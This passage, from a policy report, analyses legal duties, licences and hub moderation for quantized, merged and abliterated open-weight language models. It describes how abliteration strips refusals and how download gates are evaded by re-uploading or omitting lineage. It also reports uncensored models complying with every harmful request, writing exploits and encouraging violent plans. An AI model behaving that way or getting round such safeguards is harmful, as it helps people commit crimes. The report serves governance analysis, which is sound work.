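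Under their test, abliteration would very likely count as a substantial change, since it deliberately increases the chance of harmful answers. A Q4_K_M copy probably wouldn't, judging by the small safety changes in published tests. Two-bit files and merges would have to be checked individually. For small models, even this test would achieve less than it seems to, because none of the resulting duties would restore the refusals or require a safety test. A new provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document the change, have a copyright policy and summarise any training data used for it.

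### What does the original developer owe?

Providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission, providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties and don't need a representative, but they must still follow a copyright policy and publish the summary.

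To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, including its limitations. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider can't require payment for access. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research use or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to obtain a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences set such a user limit, so on the Commission's reading they don't qualify. A licence may include proportionate restrictions that prevent serious risks to safety or fundamental rights.

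A merge can have the same problem. If one of its parent models has a Llama licence, labelling the merge "Apache 2.0" doesn't make it open-source in this sense, though such relabelling is common on Hugging Face. This matters only to the few modifiers who become providers, because the others have no duties to be exempted from.

Developers of systemic-risk models have to assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification of that size would change the risk. This suggests that the developer's risk assessment should cover changes below that threshold, possibly including the removal of refusals. The guidelines don't state this explicitly, and developers of smaller models don't have to make such an assessment.

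Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 8B, have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, is unlikely to target an obscure volunteer account first. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to use formal powers when talks fail.

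### What does a company take on when it uses a variant?

A company can take on duties without changing a model's weights. If it offers a chatbot to the public, it generally has to design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI. Much heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. Hacker and Holweg argue that a personnel department that screens a few applicants with a general chatbot immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check every result. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, also warns that a system can move into a higher risk tier when someone uses it in a new area. The duties are the same for an unaltered Llama and a merge from an unknown account, though the merge would be harder to document.

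These rules aren't fully in force. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Under draft guidance from May 2026, authorities would treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider, such as an app maker, presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude those uses.

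According to the Commission's guidelines, a company also becomes the provider of the model itself when it builds the model into a product in the EU market even though the developer has clearly excluded that market. Someone who gets such a model through a third-party copy may never see the exclusion.

The same amendment introduced a ban that depends on safeguards rather than compute. From 2 December 2026, companies may not place an AI system on the EU market that is meant to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mayer Brown adds that the ban also covers systems without reasonable measures to prevent such content, as well as deployers who use a system to make it. A website that offers an uncensored image model could therefore break the law by not having a filter. The ban applies to images, video and audio, so it is less relevant to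 the text models in most of the studies above. A file of weights without an app around it may also not count as an AI system.

### Who pays if someone is hurt?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation, which the Commission's guidelines don't address. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. An injured person can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Companies can't use it to recover their own business losses.

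Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. This protects the typical volunteer who uploads quantizations for free. A company that builds the volunteer's file into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in the file, and it may have no one to recover the damages from.

A contract can't exclude this liability towards the injured person. The disclaimer on LM Studio's model pages, which makes the user responsible for any damage, would therefore not defeat a valid claim under the directive. But a court would first have to decide whether a file of weights is a product. The directive covers software but not mere information or source code, and weights don't clearly belong to either group.

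Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its new manufacturer. If product safety law has its own test for a substantial modification, that test applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

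A plain Q4_K_M copy is unlikely to meet the second test, since developers expect people to quantize their models and often do it themselves. A commercial merge could meet it if the merged model behaves very differently from its parents. Someone who abliterates a model increases the risk on purpose, but the developer would have foreseen this if its risk assessment covered that kind of change. A modifier isn't liable if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. That exemption is easy to apply to a machine with a new motor but hard to apply to a merge, which changes nearly every weight a little.

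Hacker and Holweg want the two EU laws to match, so that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. A company selling an abliterated model would then have neither role if courts applied the AI Act's test with the one-third threshold, but would probably have both if they used a consequence scan. They also note that someone who isn't a provider can still be liable under the directive or general tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm.

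Even if the directive applies, a claim over an uncensored model would be difficult. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A user who chose a model labelled "uncensored" can't easily argue that its failure to refuse is a defect. A person who bought an AI companion app and never learned what model it ran on would have a much better case.

### Do the laws of California and New York apply?

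California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is about 140 times the figure for the 8-billion-parameter model. Although the count includes later fine-tuning, a volunteer who fine-tunes a frontier model does not seem to become a frontier developer, because the definition covers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

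New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it close to the Californian law, including its focus on very large developers. Neither law is likely to apply to someone who quantizes, merges or abliterates a model on rented or home hardware. A large company that trained a frontier model and also published variants of it would have duties as the original developer.

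People in the United States can still sue under ordinary state law for negligence or a defective product. States differ on whether software counts as a product, and a claim over a free file of weights from a volunteer would be untested.

### What do the licences require?

Licences cover more people than these laws do, because they apply to hobbyists and apply regardless of how much compute was used. The table compares the main duties of someone who passes on a modified copy. Google released Gemma models up to Gemma 3 under its own terms, while many Qwen and Mistral models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

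| | Llama 3.1 licence | Earlier Gemma terms | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the licence text | yes | yes | yes |
| Mark changed files as changed | no express duty | yes | yes |
| Keep or add notices | a set notice from Meta | a set notice from Google | existing notices |
| Name the original | "Built with Llama", and "Llama" at the start of a new model's name | no such rule | no such rule |
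| Respect limits on use | Meta's acceptable use policy | Google's policy, which must also bind later users | none |

A quantizer can meet all of these duties by adding a few text files and choosing a suitable name. Many copies probably still fall short, since even permissively labelled models rarely include the licence text. Anyone who merges models has to comply with the licences of all the parent models. For example, a merge of two Llama 3.1 fine-tunes breaks Meta's naming rule if its name doesn't start with "Llama", even if its page credits both parents.

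Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict what people do with a model, so publishing an abliterated Qwen model under that licence doesn't breach it. But Meta's policy for Llama 3.3 forbids intentionally removing safety measures, and the "ablated" Llama 3.3 70B from the forum thread appears to break it. The policy for the earlier Gemma models has a similar rule against circumventing safety filters.

The licences also protect the developer. Under the Llama licence, anyone who uses or distributes the model must cover Meta's costs if a third party makes a claim against Meta over that use. Apache 2.0 excludes warranties and most liability as far as the law allows. These clauses bind only the developer and the licensee, so they can't take away the rights of an injured third party.

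No well-known court case seems to involve a developer enforcing a licence against a community quantization, merge or uncensored variant. The closest examples involve leaks. In 2023, Meta sent takedown notices over leaked copies of the original weights of its first LLaMA model. In early 2024, the account miqudev published quantized GGUF files of a Mistral model that a customer's employee had leaked. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and, on the model's page, only suggested that the uploader consider giving credit.

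Developers have reasons not to sue. Variants bring their models more users, many uploaders are pseudonymous, and other people may already have copied the file. A lawsuit would also raise the unsettled question of whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, a developer would have to rely on the licence as a contract, which is harder to enforce against someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to it.

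### Developer, modifier or deployer?

The case for holding developers responsible is that they know volunteers will quantize popular models and remove their refusals, because this happens routinely. A developer can test in advance how well a model's safeguards survive 4-bit rounding or a cheap attempt to remove refusals, and it has far more money and expertise than the people downstream. Hacker and Holweg make a related argument about models for writing code, which they think the Commission exempts too readily. It is cheaper for one developer to build in safeguards than for a thousand companies to add their own.

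This works well for duties to test and warn but less well for liability, because no developer can yet publish weights whose refusals reliably survive a determined attempt to remove them. If developers had to pay for whatever strangers did with their models, their only safe choice would be not to publish the weights, and even users who only wanted a smaller copy would lose access. Hacker and Holweg would generally not hold the original provider responsible when a risk comes only from the way someone else applies the model, unless the provider failed to give proper instructions or warnings. They suggest keeping a copy of the original so that investigators can check whether it produces the same harmful answer. This is easy with open-weight models if someone knows which original to use.

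One argument for holding modifiers responsible is that they made the change and often only they know exactly what it was. This argument is strongest for people who remove refusals on purpose. It is weaker for a quantizer who follows a standard recipe, since the copy may become less safe for reasons nobody predicted. Someone who merges models falls in between, because they chose the parent models but may not have known that one of them had weak refusals.

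The main objection to holding modifiers responsible is that producers of uncensored models are numerous and often pseudonymous, and a court would struggle to identify many of them or collect any money. Strict liability would fall mainly on volunteers who use a stable name and describe their work carefully. They might stop publishing or write less on their model pages, while anonymous uploaders kept publishing. A duty to state what was changed and from which model would take honest modifiers very little effort and would help everyone who later uses or modifies the model, though it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing an uncensored one.

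Deployers choose what the model is for, and the same file can be harmless in a tool for drafting fiction but dangerous in a service for people in crisis. A company with customers is also easier to find and can buy insurance. Hacker and Holweg propose that the developer test the original model in general, and that the customising company test the modified one in the setting where people will use it. The company can test the file without knowing its full history.

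But such a test can miss hidden or rare behaviour, and a small firm may lack the skills to run it properly. The firm could avoid much of the problem by using the developer's own quantization where one exists. It seems fair to expect more of a firm that picks an unknown merge.

Making deployers responsible achieves least when the user is also the wrongdoer. Someone who runs an uncensored model at home to plan a fraud is already breaking the law, and a further duty on deployers is unlikely to deter them. That harm, if it can be prevented at all, has to be prevented before the file reaches the person's computer, so the objections to holding the developer or the modifier responsible apply again.

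## What can model hubs and local apps do about it?

Model hubs can delete files, label them or restrict who downloads them, and app makers can choose which files their users see first. Neither can recall a copy someone has already downloaded, so they can more easily change what a casual user runs than make an uncensored model unavailable.

### What does Hugging Face forbid?

Hugging Face doesn't ban models just for being uncensored. Its content policy mostly restricts content based on its purpose. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes bans on content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and on content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". Another of its pages, *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, adds sexual content that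 involves minors or lacks consent, terrorist content and other people's private information. A further clause, which may apply only to users in Australia, tells uploaders to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material.

An ordinary abliterated chat model doesn't clearly break Hugging Face's rules on hacking. It may write malicious code if asked, but its maker didn't design it for that. Hugging Face could still remove it. ConductAtlas reads the terms of service as letting the company take down any content at its discretion, and the content policy allows moderation of risks outside the listed categories.

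In practice, most of these models stay up. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counts more than 6,500 models that carried tags such as "abliterated" in July. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same account kept another abliterated GLM-5.3 online. A second account's version also stayed up, although its page describes it as built for offensive cybersecurity and its makers claim to have tested it on writing working ransomware. This version is at least as clear a case under the policy's wording as the one Hugging Face removed. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's question about the difference.

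The model's name may have mattered more than its weights. If so, an uploader can stay within the rules by choosing a vaguer name, which would leave downloaders without the most informative label these files have.

### Reports, takedowns and gates

Anyone can report a repository from a menu on its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion there, with the reason for the report. Under the policy quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, staff can then ask the uploader for changes, lower the repository's ranking, add the "not for all audiences" label, disable access, or suspend the account. The policy sets no deadline for any of this.

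Copyright complaints follow a stricter procedure. A rights holder sends a takedown notice, and the uploader can answer with a counter-notice. The claimant then has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. A developer could try sending a notice against a variant that breaks the original model's licence, but would first have to claim copyright in the weights, and whether that claim would hold is legally unsettled.

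Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explains that the company prefers uploaders and users to settle problems in the open, and steps in only when necessary. This suits a quantization with a broken chat template, because both sides want it fixed. The approach works badly for uncensored variants because the maker and the downloader both want the file as it is, and anyone it might be used against probably isn't on the site. Hugging Face also leaves clear rules unenforced. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of image models made to produce pornographic pictures of celebrities, which the policy forbids outright.

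Gating is a milder restriction. Anyone can read a gated repository's page, but to download the files they have to log in, accept conditions and sometimes wait for the owner's approval. Meta gates its Llama models this way.

A gate restricts access to one repository but not to copies of the same weights elsewhere. A volunteer who has passed Meta's gate can quantize the model and publish the result without a gate, and Ollama users can get Llama 3.1 8B by typing a command. Uncensored variants are just as easy to republish. The abliterated GLM-5.3 that stayed online is gated, but one person who accepts the conditions can upload an ungated copy, which is then available to anyone who looks for it.

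Hugging Face could make gates harder to bypass by extending them to every declared descendant of a gated model. But uploaders declare the parent model themselves, so anyone could avoid the gate by leaving that field empty.

### What does Ollama put in its library?

Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) are much less specific. Users may not break the law or "transmit harmful, offensive, or illegal content". The terms don't mention uncensored models, and the only removal procedure they describe is for copyright and trademark complaints. Ollama evidently doesn't apply the word "offensive" to such models, since its library includes the Dolphin family, although the word's literal meaning would cover much of what people use uncensored fiction models for.

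Which models a hub or app carries probably matters more than its terms. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's popularity among application builders mainly to its inclusion in Ollama's library. In the 10a Labs survey, 14% of applications have instructions that mention downloading directly from Hugging Face, a third of the share that mention Ollama.

Ollama's defaults also determine the bit width and who made the file. For Qwen3 8B, Ollama could switch to Qwen's own quantization or name the quantizer on the page. It could also stop offering short names for "uncensored" models. Each change would affect everyone who accepts the default, but a determined user could still give Ollama the address of any public GGUF file on Hugging Face. LM Studio has similar influence through the files it recommends.

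### What does hosting law require?

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content its users store if it doesn't know about the content, or acts quickly once it does. It has no general duty to monitor uploads, but it must let people report illegal content, give uploaders reasons when it removes something, and apply its own terms objectively and proportionately. If a hub deletes one hacking model and leaves a similar one online, the uploader of the first could complain that the hub didn't apply its terms objectively. ConductAtlas' *DSA Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement for EU Users* notes that the uploader can take such a dispute to a certified body.

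These duties to remove content apply only if the content is illegal. No EU-wide rule makes it illegal to publish a text model that doesn't refuse, so Hugging Face can normally keep hosting an abliterated Qwen model after receiving a complaint about it. Tools for sexual abuse imagery are different. The European Commission said in July 2026 that it was examining a research report on such tools, and pointed to both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). This is an early step, well short of formal proceedings.

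The act's strictest duties, such as assessing systemic risks, apply to platforms that the Commission has designated for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has about 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably well below that threshold, unless most of its audience visits without an account.

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in the United States, a host isn't treated as the publisher of information someone else provided. The law also protects hosts that remove objectionable material in good faith. The protection doesn't cover federal crimes, intellectual property, or content the host helped create.

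A volunteer's repository on Hugging Face looks like the standard case of a site hosting someone else's work. Ollama's position is less certain for its own library, because any file it quantized itself is partly its own work. Courts would have to decide whether weights are legally "information" and whether rounding them counts as creating content. For now, EU and US law give hubs little reason to remove a lawful text model but leave them free to do so.

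### What has Nvidia's purchase changed?

Model hubs and local apps can do very little about it so far. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced that the company would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027, and the US Justice Department has asked whether it would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

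The content policy hasn't visibly changed either. ConductAtlas recorded the same text, dated April 2025, from August to late October.

The signs of what might come later are weak. The announcement, quoted by Lilly (2026) in *It's Official*, also says that Nvidia's resources can improve safety and model evaluation on the platform. That could mean testing more files before people download them, but Nvidia has announced no such plan. In July, both companies signed an open letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* reports that the signatories conceded that developers lose some control after release, and asked for targeted safeguards instead. Owners who hold that view seem unlikely to impose a general ban on uncensored variants.

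### Would it help to act against a few accounts?

10a Labs calls redistribution the "narrowest point" in the supply of uncensored models. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies it counted, while more than a thousand people produced the originals. 10a Labs argues that Hugging Face would reduce availability far more by acting against those three accounts than by pursuing the producers.

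The first premise is sound as a count of repositories, but the second is much weaker. The three accounts made 4,205 copies. Without those, 3,959 would remain, an average of slightly more than one for each of the 3,471 originals. Popular models have many copies and obscure ones have few, so some models would lose every copy, but these are probably the ones with the fewest users. The originals would also stay online, where someone else could convert them.

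Volunteers convert models on old hardware, and Hugging Face's own online tool does it for people who have no hardware of their own. In spring 2026, users were adding about 9,200 GGUF models of all kinds a month. At that rate, they match the three accounts' entire uncensored output in about two weeks. The largest account, mradermacher, works largely from requests. If it closed, the people making those requests could ask another account.

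10a Labs points to the large accounts' teams and semi-automated systems, which a newcomer would need time to copy. This suggests that shutting down those accounts would cause delays, especially for obscure models, but not that the supply would stay low.

The account Triangle104 could have provided a test. It chose models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring, and had published 936 copies, 11% of the total. After 10a Labs collected its data, the account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face. The report doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them. It says the copies persist elsewhere, but gives no figures.

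The loss would have reduced the average number of copies per original from about 2.4 to 2.1, but we can't tell from that average whether people lost access to anything. To find out, someone would have to list the 936 models, check how many already had another quantized copy, and count how many gained a new one in the following weeks. They would also need download figures to see whether users moved to those copies or gave up. Without this information, the Triangle104 case isn't evidence for or against the argument.

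Two other cases suggest that others do take over. The mradermacher account began because TheBloke, an earlier source of quantized files, had vanished. And after the image-model site Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, its users organised to download the models and upload them again to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes. Civitai had given uploaders short notice of the ban, which also gave users time to copy the models. The case shows that one site's ban can simply move the files to another, but it may overstate how quickly people would replace obscure text models, because it involved image models and a committed community.

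Acting against the accounts would also affect many models that aren't uncensored. Deleting the third-largest redistributor's account would remove about 70 other models for each uncensored one. Even mradermacher's volunteers quantize ordinary models that may have no other small copy.

The concentration of copies in a few accounts is a better argument for labelling. Large accounts generate their description pages by script, so a single script change could add a plain statement that the parent model had its refusals removed. If the three accounts agreed, more than half of future copies might carry the label, and no user would lose a file. A well-known account with a stable name also has more reason to cooperate than an anonymous one that expects a ban.

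### What else could reduce the risk?

Other measures differ mainly in who pays and which variants they reach.

| Measure | Main cost | Variants it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Official quantizations | some computing and upkeep for the developer | plain quantizations |
| Safety results for each file | testing time for the uploader, app maker or hub | quantizations and merges |
| Verified lineage | checks by the hub at upload | all, though it identifies families better than exact parents |
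| Warnings in apps | a little programming, and users' patience | merges and uncensored variants, if users didn't already know |
| Filtering dangerous material from training data | work before training, and some loss of useful knowledge | everything made from future models |

Official quantizations are the easiest of these to provide. The developer has the original chat template and can test the exact file that people will run. How much this helps depends on the apps, since LM Studio may well offer bartowski's copy of a Qwen model before Qwen's own. Developers would have to persuade app makers to use the official file by default, and volunteers would still have to supply the sizes that developers leave out.

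Safety results would be most useful for merges, which have no developer to test them, and for quantizations below 4 bits. A paired test with 980 prompts and answers of about 200 tokens would take

980 × 200 ÷ 72 ≈ 2,700 seconds,

or 45 minutes, at the speed llama.cpp's developers measured for Llama 3.1 8B at Q4_K_M. At the same speed, all 32 files that mradermacher usually makes of a model would take about a day, before anyone had judged the answers. The published result should include the file's checksum, or an uploader could attach it to a different file.

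Hugging Face already shows something similar for another risk. According to Australia's online safety regulator, users can see the results of a scan for malicious code before they download a model. The scan doesn't test how the model will answer.

For uncensored variants, published results could backfire, because an official score would help users find the models that refuse least. Makers already advertise low refusal rates. The account behind the removed GLM-5.3 model claims its remaining version refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests, and Venice.ai reportedly gives a figure of 2.2% for the model it commissioned.

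To verify a model's lineage, hubs need a check that uploaders can't skip. Bin Adil and Aamir's method reads up to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, checking one file from each of 9,200 new GGUF models a month would mean reading about 2.8 TB, a small amount for a site that stores millions of models. The check would catch missing or false family names and help hubs apply the original model's licence terms and access gates to models derived from it. It would often fail to tell a quantized original from a quantized abliteration.

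Hugging Face could sign a statement for each file made with its own conversion tool, recording the source repository, the llama.cpp version and the settings used. The tool already has this information, and the statement would save people from having to infer the parent model from the weights. It wouldn't cover how the parent was made, but the parent could have its own statement.

App warnings help people who don't know what they are running, such as someone who picks a fiction merge without realising that one of its parents was uncensored. They don't stop someone who searched for "abliterated". If an app warned about every third-party file, users would see the warning on nearly every download and learn to ignore it. It would be more useful to warn only about models with an uncensored ancestor or an unknown parent, but the app can only do this if the model's lineage is recorded correctly.

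Training data is filtered before a model reaches a hub or local app. Removing a model's refusals can't reveal something it never learned. NPR reports early research in which leaving out material related to biological weapons made models less likely to give harmful information. Every quantization, merge and abliteration of such a model would also lack that knowledge, a result no hub policy can achieve.

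The method can't change models that are already public, and someone with the missing texts could train a model on them or paste them into a conversation. It also works better against some dangers than others. Helping with a scam call takes no rare knowledge, and finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. The International AI Safety Report, as NPR quotes it, makes the same point about features useful in medicine and research.

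### Should uncensored variants stay available?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, the tool that automates abliteration, compares AI models to search engines. He told NPR that criminal use follows from models being tools. He told Stokel-Walker that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more.

His objection to a few companies deciding what AI may say has some merit. Models refuse some political and harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, and users have no say in where the line is. Governments and large companies can remove refusals themselves, so a ban on public copies would mostly affect people with less power. The comparison with search engines is weaker. A search company can drop a result or comply with a court order, but nobody can update a model on a stranger's laptop. A model also writes new instructions for each user, and some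 abliterated models encourage violent plans.

Security work is the most practical reason to keep the variants. Defenders need to reproduce attacks, and ordinary models often refuse to help. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes a founder of Abliteration.ai who wants defenders to "move as fast as possible". A critic in the same report, Andrew Yoon, likens abliterated models to sociopaths and expects people to use them for harm. The service had no robust identity checks. Some security companies prefer to train an existing model for the task, so some of this work doesn't depend on public uncensored files. Vetted access could serve many other defenders, but it would shut out students and independent researchers, who often have no employer to vouch for them.

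Safety researchers also use these variants, for example as a comparison when they measure how quantization affects refusals. Abliteration builds on a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues. Arditi told Stokel-Walker he feels "a bit torn" about the models' availability.

Any local model, including a plain quantization, lets people discuss an illness or a legal problem without sending it to a company. Privacy is therefore a reason to use an uncensored model only if the original refuses the subject.

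On the other side, some US lawmakers want limits. After a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said it was frightening how easily people could get software to "build weapons of mass destruction". He described the models' source as a black market, though NPR points out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets. A demonstration like this can show that a model answers dangerous questions, but not whether its instructions would work.

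The evidence on hacking is more concrete. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that in separate tests a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Users can often avoid known flaws by updating their browser.

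Weidmann's allies can reply that a determined criminal will remove the refusals anyway. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but distinguishes between doing it oneself and offering the result to everyone. His point is strongest for people with little skill or patience, and the popularity of easily installed models among application builders suggests that convenience matters. His argument supports removing models that their makers advertise for crime and keeping uncensored models out of defaults. It is a weaker reason for deleting every abliterated model, since that would also affect novelists and security testers.

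A complete ban could also push abliterated models to sites with no moderators, where researchers would find them harder to count. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available if hubs take these models down.
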